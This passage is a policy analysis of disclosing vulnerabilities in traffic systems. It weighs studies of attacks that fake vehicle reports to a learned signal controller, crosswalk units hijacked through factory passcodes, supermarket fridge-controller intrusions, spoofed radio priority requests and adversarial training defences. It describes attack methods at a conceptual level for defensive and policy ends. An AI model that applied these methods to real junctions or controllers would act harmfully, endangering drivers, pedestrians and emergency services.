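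A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. Google Project Zero says they quickly work out the details, so it sees little point in keeping those secret for more than 30 days after a fix. A phone may update itself within that time, but a road agency may need much longer to reach all its signal cabinets. A vendor that issues a fix quietly may therefore expose the agencies that are slow to install it.

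A traffic researcher could address some of these problems by publishing only a warning at the deadline and withholding the method until most cities had installed the fix. CERT/CC's policy allows more time when a repair is unusually hard, so this would fit the existing rules, though loosely. Someone would still have to find out when most cities had installed the fix, and it's possible that neither the vendor nor the researcher would know.

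## Whether published attacks give attackers something they lacked

A published attack helps an attacker only if it contains something he didn't already have. He may know that a signal controller is vulnerable but be unable to reach it, or he may have access but not know what to send. In October 2026, Saleh and colleagues reported an experiment that gave several attackers the same access to a simulated junction but very different amounts of knowledge, which helps to separate the effect of knowledge from that of access.

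### A clever attack and a crude one

The attacker sits beside the north approach of the Cologne junction and can make the learned controller count more vehicles waiting there than there are. In the main version of the attack, she first watches the junction in ordinary traffic, records the two queues on her approach and the phase the controller chooses each time, and trains an imitation of the controller on these records. The imitation has no information about the other three approaches, so it predicts the controller's choice correctly only 79% of the time, compared with 99% for an imitation trained on reports from the whole junction. Before each decision, she uses the imitation to calculate which false queue is most likely to change the controller's choice of phase.

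Saleh and colleagues limited the attacker to ten false vehicles in each lane, or 20 in all. The average wait at the junction rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds. On her own approach the wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8. The controller gave her approach a green light 66% of the time instead of 46%.

They then tried a rule in which the attacker reports the longest queue the limit allows at every decision. The attacker doesn't need to imitate anything or watch the lights. The table of average waits shows that this did slightly more damage than the trained attack.

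| Attacker | Ten false vehicles per lane | Twenty per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Adds a random number of vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Always reports the longest queue allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Trained attack, sees only her own approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Trained attack, sees the whole junction | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Has the controller's model, limited to realizable changes | 17.0 s | not reported |
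| Has the model, can also erase real vehicles and alter every approach | 56.4 s | not reported |

The last two rows come from a separate set of runs, in which the trained attack gave 16.4 seconds. Even with full access to the model, an attacker therefore gained almost nothing unless she could also make changes that are impossible from the roadside.

The crude rule works because the attacker's only useful move is to add false vehicles, and a longer false queue generally makes the controller favor her approach more. The trained attack mostly does the same thing, reporting as many vehicles as possible.

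An attacker who can already send false reports, and knows that the controller accepts them without checking, can cause an average wait of 17.5 seconds without the paper. The paper's trained method causes about 15.4, so publishing it adds nothing to the delay. The paper is more useful to an attacker who has a working transmitter but doesn't know that the reports go unchecked. Learning this fact, which the abstract could state in one sentence, lets her raise the average wait from 5.3 seconds to 17.5, and it accounts for nearly all the help the paper gives attackers.

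Announcing this attack's effect while withholding its method would still give an attacker most of what they need, though it would also give an operator most of what they need to start checking the vehicle reports. But the 2018 study of I-SIG had already shown publicly that false vehicle reports can mislead a signal system, so the October paper can't have revealed much about the channel either.

An intruder who copies a published method unchanged can even do worse than one who has read nothing. Saleh and colleagues adapted two techniques from earlier papers, and one of them did about as well as their own. The other attacks only when the controller is nearly undecided between phases. That condition held at just 4% of decisions, and the attack left the average wait unchanged. Saleh and colleagues point out that this technique would need retuning for each junction.

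The results come from a preprint by Saleh and colleagues about one junction, and the controller they examined in most detail was among the more vulnerable. When they trained five other controllers in the same way, the trained attack raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The attack still lengthened waits when they raised or lowered the amount of traffic by 20%.

Training the attacker might matter more once operators start checking reports. The trained attacker sent false reports at 77% of decisions, while the crude one sent them at every decision. A queue that stays at its maximum through a long green light should also be fairly easy to spot. Saleh and colleagues suggest testing whether reported queues grow faster than is physically possible but leave this for later work, so it is unclear how much better the trained attacker would do against such a check.

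The method also matters more when the most damaging false report is hard to guess. Someone with a valid credential and no interest in scheduling algorithms might never have thought of falsely reporting the late vehicle that held up I-SIG. Liu and colleagues' attack on forecasting models is closer to the Cologne case, because choosing the sensors carefully added little to the damage.

### Worse than a fixed plan?

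On the same Cologne traffic, a fixed-time plan produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds, longer than under any realizable attack in the study, including the crude rule with twenty false vehicles per lane. An operator who noticed the false reports and went back to the fixed plan would therefore have increased the average wait.

The comparison depends heavily on how well the fixed plan was tuned, and an attacker with a larger budget might have made the learned controller worse than the fixed plan, as in Stern and Kiani's simulation. Still, the Cologne figures are a reason for caution about headlines, because the attack tripled the average wait but erased only about 30% of what the city had gained by installing the controller (10.1 seconds out of 33.6).

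### What intruders have used on the street

At many American crossings, a push-button unit plays spoken messages that tell blind people when to wait and when to walk. On the weekend of 12 April 2025, some units in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City played imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg instead, as AFP reported in *Silicon Valley crosswalks hacked to mock Musk, Zuckerberg* (2025). Most people took it as a prank, but LFLegal (2025), a disability-rights law site, pointed out that the intruders had deleted safety messages blind pedestrians rely on.

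The intruders needed very little secret information. A phone and the factory passcode were enough, according to heise online's *US traffic light hack*. The manufacturer, Polara, had for years offered its configuration app in the public app stores, the Mountain View Voice reported. Thomson, writing in The Register, found the passcode in Polara's documentation and noted that a well-known hacker had explained in a video the year before how the units worked. The passcode worked only on units whose owners had not changed it, and Hernandez reported in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password* that Caltrans had never changed the manufacturer's passwords on the affected crossings.

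It is unclear how much the video contributed. Polara had already published the app and the passcode, so a determined person could have put them together. But the app had been available for years, and this wave of tampering came the year after the video showed a large audience what it could do. That timing is consistent with Bostrom's attention hazard. The security company Bitdefender noted at the time that nobody had claimed responsibility, so we don't know whether the intruders had seen the video.

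In 2026 it happened again in Denver, where two crossings on East Colfax Avenue broadcast vulgar messages about Donald Trump. The city's transport department told CBS News (*Denver crosswalks hacked to transmit vulgar anti-Trump messaging*) that the buttons were newly installed and weren't meant to be working yet. They still had a factory password, which the department had since learned "is easy to find online". Bitdefender (2026) linked the incident to the previous year's tampering. By then, news coverage had probably done far more than the original video to spread knowledge of the weakness, which the intruders apparently learned about before the people installing the buttons did.

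Nobody in these incidents falsified a traffic reading or attacked a trained model. Many published attacks, including the trained one at Cologne, calculate gradients, which show how each small change to a model's input would alter its output. In broader research with people from industry, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues also couldn't identify a single attacker who does this in practice, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

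*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that in intrusion detection, where models look for hostile traffic on computer networks, a real attacker doesn't have the deployed model and normally can't query it. It reports the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and are trivial to generate. The longest-queue rule at Cologne is an attack of this kind.

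The absence of known cases is not strong evidence, though. An attacker who calculates a disguise that gets past a detector leaves no sign of how she chose it, and many victims never find out that anyone got past. A criminal could also get a similar result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that she might alter a file at random, keep the changes that help and repeat. Even then, a published attack could help her by showing what to aim for. Such trial and error is easier with a copy of a malware detector, which she can query all day in private, than at a junction that makes one decision every ten seconds in front of waiting drivers.

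### What happens after a flaw becomes public

Crosswalk incidents are too few to show whether publication causes attacks, but researchers can compare many flaws in ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws made public in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was no higher.

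Judging by these results, full disclosure mainly makes attacks happen sooner. That may do little harm to an organisation that installs updates within days, but a road agency that takes years to reach its signal cabinets would face the earlier attacks with almost all its equipment still unrepaired. Mitra and Ransbotham also found a stronger effect in periods when many flaws became public together, presumably because defenders had too much to do. Their comparison is observational, since researchers choose which flaws to publish in full, and they may choose the ones that would have attracted attackers anyway.

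A more recent case involved the controllers on supermarket fridges and freezers. Like signal controllers, these are small computers that technicians can adjust remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* reports that on 11 and 12 October 2026, intruders took over these controllers at as many as 700 sites, mainly French supermarkets, and turned up the temperature. A second wave in early November reached retailers in at least 12 European countries.

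Flaws in such controllers had been public for months. In February, CISA published an advisory on 23 flaws that the security company Claroty had found in one range from the American manufacturer Copeland. On 12 August, Climate Control News' *Warning to update controllers* (2026) told the trade about serious flaws in Copeland and Danfoss equipment and urged readers to install the fixes. The attacks came two months later, but the timing alone does not show that the research helped the attackers.

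The evidence doesn't establish that publication gave the attackers something they lacked. Cybernews' *Supermarket hacking spree hits second fridge supplier* reported in October that there was no evidence yet that the intruders had used the flaws Claroty found. They had other possible routes. A scan on 13 October found almost 2,900 Danfoss systems in France that anyone could reach over the internet. US agencies later listed weak log-ins and internet exposure alongside unpatched flaws as ways in, according to FleetOwner's *U.S. agencies urge stronger cybersecurity for industrial refrigeration and cold chain systems*. France has blamed the Iranian government for the attacks, and a state could probably have found its own way in.

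There is somewhat better evidence that publication helps less ambitious attackers. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) describes research by the company SecurityScorecard into hijacked Copeland controllers, some of which were sending spam. The researchers believe the intruders most likely got in through one of the 23 flaws published in February, though they rate their overall confidence as low to medium. Spammers looking for cheap computers are the sort of attackers Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind, able to use a flaw but perhaps not to discover it.

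The clearest sign that attackers read disclosures came in November. The security company VulnCheck published 14 flaws in another Copeland product, the XWEB EVO, after notifying the manufacturer and helping it fix them. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Hackers Probe Newly Disclosed Flaws in Copeland Refrigeration Controllers* that attackers quickly targeted two of the flaws. VulnCheck's decoy devices began receiving probes for both less than two hours after publication, according to ThreatRoundup's *Copeland’s Orphaned Fridge Controllers Got Probed Within Two Hours* (2026). VulnCheck did not link the probes to the supermarket attacks.

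Johnson (2026), in *Researchers continue to find serious vulnerabilities in internet connected refrigerators*, writes that patches are available and only older versions remain exposed, but ThreatRoundup writes that no patch is coming because Copeland ended support for the product in March. ThreatRoundup also dates the probes to 12 November, a day before Johnson says VulnCheck published, so whoever ran them may have been working from an earlier, shorter notice.

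Attackers were also already interested in these controllers. Max Günther of the security company XBOW set up decoys that imitated the affected models and seemed to belong to a chain of pizza shops. Within a day strangers were probing them, and someone apparently logged in and defrosted the virtual pizzas. A controller on the open internet was therefore likely to attract intruders that month whatever VulnCheck did. The disclosure seems to have changed which flaws they tried.

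Attacks can follow publication this quickly only when the targets can be reached over the internet. An attacker with a program that tests for a flaw can run it against every reachable controller in the world for almost nothing. The Intelight signal controllers that Lemon found online are exposed in this way. To send false vehicle reports, however, an attacker has to transmit within radio range of one junction, using a credential that the junction accepts. A paper on the Cologne attack is therefore unlikely to cause a rush of attempts within two hours.

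### Whether someone else would have found it

If others would soon find a flaw anyway, publishing it gives attackers only a short head start. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known estimate of how often this happens. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they studied more than 200 secret software flaws and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such flaws in a year.

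For a flaw that stays open for n years at a yearly rate r, the chance that someone else finds it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within six years is 1 − 0.943⁶, or about 30%. Over twelve years, the average life of a signal controller, it is about 51%. On these figures, a researcher who kept quiet for six years would probably have kept the flaw out of other people's hands, but he shouldn't count on that for the whole life of the equipment.

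The rate may not apply to traffic systems. The flaws RAND studied were mostly in widely used software, which many people examine. Far fewer people have examined a signal controller, so its flaws could stay hidden for longer. On the other hand, RAND could count a flaw as found only when the discovery became public. Its figures therefore omit the people a city most needs to worry about, criminals who find a flaw and keep it secret.

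The calculation also assumes the same chance every year, but interest in a product can rise suddenly. Within about six weeks of the first supermarket attacks, researchers had disclosed or reported new flaws in refrigeration controllers from three manufacturers. One researcher, Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck, began examining Copeland's product after reading about embarrassing lapses in another company's device. A criminal who read the same description could also have decided to examine Copeland's product.

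Some of these flaws were easy to find. Carlo Meijer of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue found six in a Danfoss controller in under an hour, according to Network Security Magazine's *Six Unpatched Danfoss Refrigeration Controller Flaws Could Allow Remote Takeover Without Login*. Midnight Blue withheld the technical details because no fix existed. That was sensible, but the main protection for a flaw this easy to find is that few capable people have looked, and a yearly rate of 5.7% no longer applies once several do.

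Secrecy may be more valuable when an attacker needs something that is hard to obtain. In late October, Neil McCourt of the British company Omega Solutions found a serious flaw in controllers made by Resource Data Management (RDM), which many British supermarkets use. Cybernews' *Secret rescue saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from hackers* reports that the authorities and the experts involved still refuse to explain how to find or exploit it. RDM told the BBC that an attacker would have needed to get a piece of hardware. If so, few people could have found the flaw by accident, and attackers might have learned from a published account which hardware to buy.

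The idea of rediscovery, in which two people independently find the same programming mistake, doesn't fit attacks on trained models very well. Anyone who has read a textbook on adversarial perturbations can try the general technique on a new forecasting model. At Cologne, the strongest realizable attack was a rule that someone with no expertise might think of. The chance that someone else will find such an attack therefore depends mostly on whether anyone wants to find one.

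### What AI changes

AI affects how hard it is to find a flaw and how hard it is to turn a description of that flaw into a working attack. If AI makes flaws easier to find, a published account adds less, because attackers will find more of them without help. But if it makes working attacks easier to write, a less skilled person can do more with a published account, and withholding the code protects less than it used to.

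Google's use of Big Sleep to find flaws and Lawfare's point about faster attack-writing suggest that both changes are under way in ordinary software, but there seems to be no comparable evidence for traffic equipment. Experts also don't always need AI. Mynavi News' *冷蔵・冷凍設備の制御装置に6件の脆弱性、認証なしで乗っ取りの恐れ* (2026) reports that Midnight Blue found six flaws in refrigeration controllers by hand, without AI. An expert could already find a flaw in neglected equipment like that with almost no effort. AI might matter more by letting non-experts do the same and by letting experts examine many more products.

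The finding that real attackers don't calculate gradients may also be out of date. They presumably avoided it partly because the mathematics takes skill and time and simpler attacks worked well enough. An AI system that writes the program removes much of the need for skill and time, but simpler attacks may still be good enough. At the Cologne junction, the simple attack did at least as well.

AI also does little to help attackers gain physical access. It might help someone find a controller exposed to the internet or a password in a manual, but it can't get them physically close to a junction. A paper that explained how to obtain a valid credential would therefore still give attackers something they lack, even if AI could reproduce everything else in it.

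If AI raised the yearly chance of rediscovery from 5.7% to a hypothetical 20%, the chance that someone else would find a flaw within six years would rise from about 30% to 74%. Staying silent for that long would then probably protect no one. Over 90 days, the chance would rise only from about 1.5% to 5.4%. Faster rediscovery is a strong argument against keeping flaws secret for years, but a much weaker one against giving an operator three months' warning.

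## Whether operators and vendors can act on what is published

Three months' warning helps a city only if the city or its vendor can act on it. Researchers who publish attacks usually say the work will lead to defences, and in traffic control it has led to several. Road agencies may not be able to adopt these defences, however, and some own equipment with flaws that software cannot fix.

### Training a forecasting model on attacks

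The 2022 paper that attacked GraphWaveNet also tested a remedy, adversarial training. While the model is still learning, software alters some of its input to do as much damage as possible, and then adjusts the model to forecast well in spite of the changes. In symbols, training looks for the model settings θ that

minimise, over θ, the largest value of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) that any permitted δ can produce.

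Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so the software approximates it in a few steps.

On the Bay Area data, the undefended model's error rose from 2.03 to about 6.15 under attack. After adversarial training, Liu and colleagues measured an error of 2.09 without an attack and about 2.45 with one. The training made forecasts about 3% worse when there was no attack, but removed roughly nine-tenths of the error the attack added. Other defences did less well. Blending pairs of training examples raised the error without an attack to 2.31, and a standard penalty on large model weights gave no protection.

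These figures come from four fairly simple attacks. Each picked its sensors at random or by a fixed property of the road network, such as the number of neighbours, and then altered them by a standard method. The comparison leaves out the team's own attack, which picks the most influential sensors at each moment and had done the most damage to the undefended model (an error of 6.47). The 2022 results therefore do not show whether the defence could withstand the attack that the paper introduced.

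Two of the three researchers filled that gap a year later. In *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) found that protection depends on which sensors the software attacks during training. Attacking the same well-connected sensors every time gave poor protection, because a real attacker can choose others. Attacking 80% of the sensors at once made training unstable, and attacking a randomly chosen 10% worked better.

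They then trained a second neural network to choose the 10%. It earns a reward when its choice does more damage than the 2022 method's, so it keeps searching for the forecasting model's weak points. Because those points shift, the model can lose its resistance to earlier attacks. To prevent this, the software also trains the model to keep its forecasts close to those its previous version made from unaltered readings.

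The table shows average errors over five runs on the Bay Area speeds and on a second Californian dataset that records traffic flow. The 2022 attack alters 20% of the sensors.

| Training | Speed, no attack | Speed, attacked | Flow, no attack | Flow, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.78 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 106.2 |
| Standard, random sensors | 1.89 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| Standard, sensors chosen by the 2022 attack | 1.94 | 2.23 | 24.7 | 27.5 |
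| The 2023 method | 1.80 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 27.5 |

Any of the three defences is far better than none. The differences between them are small, and on the speed data they are about as large as the variation from one run to the next. Protection harms the everyday forecast more on the flow data, where the 2023 method made it 9% worse. A city using that method would have the worse forecast every day, even though an attack may never come.

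In the middle rows, training on the published attack protected the model hardly any better than training on randomly chosen sensors. This matters to the dispute about publication because defenders could have borrowed the random method from image recognition without reading the 2022 paper. The paper probably helped defenders mainly by showing that forecasting models needed adversarial training at all.

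The 2023 tests were harder than those of 2022 because the attacker altered twice as many sensors as in training, and further tests altered up to all of them. But all the attacks used the same five-step search for damaging changes, and none could change a reading by more than the maximum used in training. The main results do not include attacks by the network trained to pick the most damaging sensors to alter, which would have been an obvious test. Tramèr and colleagues broke many published defences, so an operator should treat these numbers as evidence of protection against known attacks only.

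The code for both papers is online, so a vendor with its own model and archive could repeat the training. A city that buys its forecasts from a navigation company can do little except ask whether the company has done so.

### Catching false data, and filling the gaps

An operator can also check the data going into a model without changing the model itself. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) describes a detector for navigation apps, which rely on phones to report traffic. The paper cites a demonstration in which someone slowly dragged a cart full of phones along a street and Google Maps showed heavy congestion.

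The usual detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. An attacker who knows this can keep her false reports within the normal range. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore first trained a simulated attacker that makes chosen roads look slower so that drivers take worse routes. They then trained a detector against that attacker, then a new attacker against that detector, and repeated this until neither side gained much by changing its strategy. The detector uses the reported travel time on every road over the last few steps to decide whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, and a false one carries a fixed penalty, which discourages the detector from raising an alarm every time a crash or football match disrupts traffic.

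This is the only defence considered here that its developers tested against an attacker trained to evade it. On two invented road networks and a simplified map of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, it kept total travel time 4%, 34% and 14% lower than the best alternative defence did. It is less clear how much harm still gets through, because Eghtesad and colleagues write in their results that the detector limits the increase in travel time "by" 35%, 24% and 38%, but in their conclusion that it limits the increase "to" 34%. If the second wording is right, a determined attacker could still make journeys about a third longer. The conclusion also lists a 22% advantage for the detector over its rivals, but the results section has that figure for the attack.

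The Sioux Falls map has only 24 junctions, and the simulation assumes that an alarm immediately stops all further false data. In practice, someone would have to block the untrusted phones or go back to historical averages. A navigation company could do that, but a city's traffic department normally has no control over the app, even though the diverted cars end up on its streets.

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software of the same name that sits between the sensors and the signal controller. When another program flags the readings as suspect, MDRC estimates what the sensors should have reported and passes the estimate to the controller. It uses a neural network trained to remove random noise from recorded traffic data. At a junction, the network reconstructs the traffic in much the same way, using recent readings and the previous signal phase. The team trains it on several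 cities, so a new city needs to supply only about a hundred samples.

The defence leaves the controller unchanged, which should appeal to an agency that can't afford a new one. In simulations based on traffic in New York and the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou, average travel time was lower than with an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, by 6.77% under attack and 12.75% when sensors had failed.

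Results varied widely around those averages. With half the sensors missing in one Hangzhou simulation, MDRC cut the average journey from 868 seconds to 395, well below the 496 seconds under a fixed-time plan. In one of the Jinan simulations, it cut the average from 1,210 seconds to 912, but the average under the fixed plan was only 369. The fixed plan beat MDRC in six of the fifteen combinations of controller and traffic data that the team tried with half the sensors missing. An operator who installed MDRC would still need to know when to switch to the fixed plan already stored in the cabinet.

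Two of the attacks in the study query the controller to find the false readings that most disturb its decisions, but neither adapts to MDRC, the recovery step. An attacker who knew about MDRC would look for false readings that survive it, and the study reports no experiments with such an attacker. The team also bypassed the alarm and applied MDRC directly to readings they had altered, although MDRC doesn't start if the alarm misses an attack.

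Li and colleagues tested their system in conditions closer to those on a real street than the others did. At a junction in an unnamed city, they connected four roadside radars, a computer and a commercial signal controller, and ran the system for just over nine hours. It made 32,389 passes from sensing to control and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. However, they timed MDRC separately, at about 28 milliseconds per decision, so the long run is better evidence about the surrounding equipment than about MDRC. They also took an hour of real readings from twelve detector channels, blanked out half of them and had MDRC fill in the gaps. This tested how MDRC handles sensor failure, since nobody had falsified the remaining readings.

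None of these four papers names a road agency that has adopted its defence. That isn't surprising for the two from 2026, but the first has been public for four years. The forecasting defences may have reached commercial products without any announcement, since companies rarely describe how they train their models. Still, there is so far better evidence that published attacks inspire defences than that those defences protect cities.

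### When the repair is a new device

Software defences don't help when the weakness is in a radio standard. Dutch ambulances, fire engines and buses use a short-range radio system called KAR to request green lights. Security engineer Alwin Peppels, whose finding led to the Dutch replacement programme, discovered that an outsider could send the same request. The lights cannot distinguish it from a real one, so an attacker can turn them green or red from a distance, according to NL Times' *Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights vulnerable to hackers* (2024).

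The flaw affects older traffic lights, while newer types use different systems and are not susceptible, as DutchNews' *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) explains. Some junctions already have the newer lights, but workers have to install them at each of the others, which the road authorities expect to take until at least 2030.

heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030* compares the danger to a film in which a gang turns every light in a city green at once. If Dutch cabinets have the usual hardware check against conflicting greens, an attacker could not give green to crossing traffic. She could still favour one road over another for as long as she kept sending requests, with no need to falsify a sensor reading or understand the timing program.

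It is hard to tell how much publication helped. According to heise online, the authorities acted after Peppels presented the flaw at a conference, which suggests that it did help. But they were presumably replacing old lights anyway, and 2030 may simply be when they would have finished. If so, publication saved no time, and no benefit offset any risk it added. If publication halved the wait, it was worthwhile as long as it less than doubled the risk per year.

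The authorities have one precaution that needs no new equipment, which is to switch off radio priority at a vulnerable junction, if the controller allows it. Ambulances would then wait at that light every day to prevent an attack that might not happen, so an authority might reasonably leave the system on and accept the risk. A researcher who says that operators can always take some interim step should consider what harm that step could do, and to whom.

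American railways have had a similar weakness for much longer. A device on the last wagon of a freight train receives radio commands from the locomotive, including the command to brake, but doesn't properly check who sent them. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker could therefore send her own brake commands, which might stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail.

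The researcher Neil Smith reported the flaw to the US government in 2012. CISA published its advisory thirteen years later, on 10 July 2025. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known for 20 years.

No patch followed, and Siemens, one of the manufacturers, told customers that none is planned and that it has no specific countermeasure for its products, because the weakness is in the shared protocol. It referred operators to CISA's general security guidance. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace the old devices, according to the advisory text quoted in mbgsec's security blog post *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025). A single railway would find it hard to switch first, since its locomotives presumably have to work with other companies' wagons.

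The blogger praises CISA for supporting researchers who turned to full disclosure after everything else had failed. The case is strong evidence against the view that a private warning is enough, because thirteen years is longer than the average life of a traffic signal controller. If the railways had started replacing the devices in 2012, they could have finished by now. The case is weaker evidence that publication would have made them start. So far, the advisory has given railways a public reason to hurry but no way to repair the trains they run today.

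The severity score may also have made it easier to wait. CISA rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 7.2 on a newer one. mbgsec points out that the score is lowered because the attacker has to be within radio range, and doubts that the scale suits industrial equipment. Someone who wants to stop a train can easily get near the line. Similarly, a traffic-signal flaw that works only from the roadside scores lower than one that works over the internet, although anyone can stand at the roadside.

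### An agency that asked for help

In December 2025, Georgia's transport department began working with researchers at Georgia Tech to secure the state's road network. The work covers cameras, sensors, message boards and programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that run machinery. On reversible motorway lanes, these computers raise and lower the gates that control which way traffic may enter. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026), an article on an industrial security news site, describes the project's first months.

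The researchers first collected data from the state's networks, then used it to assess threats and build a proof-of-concept model for detecting certain irregularities. One team also runs a digital twin, a simulated copy of the department's network, to study how the controllers behave without operating gates on real roads. The project includes city and county equipment connected to the state's systems, which matters because smaller agencies are the least likely to have security staff.

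This arrangement deals with several weaknesses of the published studies. The department can tell researchers which equipment matters, and its engineers can say whether an alarm would be useful or merely annoying. When researchers find a flaw, they can report it to an owner who already wants to hear about it. The department also has a practical reason to take part now, because it is testing AI that spots crashes, stalled vehicles and wrong-way drivers on its cameras and expects to automate more of its responses across the state.

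But the project is less than a year old, and gHale's account describes only plans and early demonstrations. It gives no figures for how well the detection works and mentions no published defence that the department has adopted. Georgia also has a large university with a security department nearby, unlike a town with forty signals and one technician. An attack paper written for readers with doctorates won't help that technician much. He could use a one-page notice that names the equipment and the setting to change.

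### Whether publicity makes vendors faster

There is better evidence that publication speeds up fixes when a vendor can write a patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Vendors also fixed severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source developers were faster than closed-source companies.

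If that ratio stayed constant over time, the average wait for a patch would fall by the same factor, for example from ten months to four. Publication would then make users safer if they installed the patch at once and publication multiplied the monthly risk of attack by less than two and a half.

Road agencies do not install fixes immediately. Suppose an agency needs a further twelve months to visit all its cabinets after the vendor releases a fix. Publication then cuts the total time from 22 months to 16, and it reduces the overall risk only if the monthly risk rises by less than 37.5%. If the agency takes three years, the total falls from 46 months to 40, and the limit drops to 15%. The longer the agency takes, the smaller the increase in monthly risk that a faster vendor can offset.

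The study has other limits as a guide to traffic control. The flaws were in ordinary software and date from the early 2000s, when vendors were less used to receiving reports. The researchers also couldn't choose at random which flaws to publish. The direction of the effect is still believable. It matches what happened with the Sensys detectors, whose maker found a software fix within months of Cerrudo's public post. The Dutch lights and the American trains don't contradict it, because no vendor had a patch to release there.

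### Duties in European law

A legislature can make vendors and operators act when publicity doesn't. The European Union now has three laws that affect traffic systems, but each leaves gaps.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products that connect to a network or another device, which would normally include a signal controller. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. These reporting duties cover products that were already on the market.

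The reporting duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. Neither a conference paper nor a private report like the one Lemon sent to Q-Free triggers it. Research becomes more relevant on 11 December 2027, when the Act's other duties begin. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for reports, and must deal with flaws without delay throughout a support period. That period must reflect how long the product is expected to be used, and normally last at least five years. A signal controller may stay on the street for 12 years or more, so buyers should check how long the manufacturer has promised to support it. Equipment sold before 11 December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies it, so they would not cover the old Dutch lights.

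The NIS2 Directive requires road authorities responsible for traffic management and operators of intelligent transport systems to manage security risks, including by handling vulnerabilities and addressing the security of their suppliers. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. The directive exempts public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their general activity. A national road agency could hardly claim that exemption, but a town council that also runs schools and parks might. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many missed the deadline.

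NIS2 requires operators to take account of the state of the art when they decide which precautions are proportionate, though it doesn't oblige anyone to read attack papers. Once researchers have shown publicly that a controller accepts false vehicle reports, an operator will find it harder to argue after an attack that nobody could have foreseen it. Publication may therefore have some legal effect even when it doesn't lead to a patch.

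The AI Act comes closest to the subject of the attack papers. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to manipulate them, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

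Whether the duty to resist adversarial inputs applies depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. Software that detects wrong-way drivers would probably qualify. A reinforcement-learning controller is harder to classify. Its vendor could argue that it only reduces waiting, since it chooses among safe phases and a separate hardware unit blocks conflicting greens. An opponent could reply that a jam can hold up an ambulance. The vendor's argument would be stronger for a forecasting model that only suggests routes. If regulators accept this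 argument, the duty will not apply to most of the models that researchers have attacked.

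## Whether disclosure rules made for software fit trained models

Where the law puts no duty on a vendor, researchers depend on coordinated disclosure. Security specialists developed this procedure for ordinary software, where a flaw is usually in one product and its maker can patch it. A researcher who finds a weakness in a trained model may have no maker to report it to, and there may be no patch.

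Software disclosure rules suit some attacks on traffic systems well enough. If a signal controller accepts vehicle reports without checking them, its vendor can add a check and issue an update. The rules are least suited to attacks on forecasting models, because researchers usually attack a published design rather than a product.

### Where the procedure breaks down

A researcher who finds a weakness in GraphWaveNet, the forecasting model that Liu and colleagues attacked in 2022, would find it hard to decide whom to tell. Academics published the design, so anyone can build a model from it, and its inventors can't repair a copy that someone else has trained. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked who is responsible for a weakness in a learning method. They concluded that the people who wrote the original paper come closest to being a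 vendor but fit the role badly.

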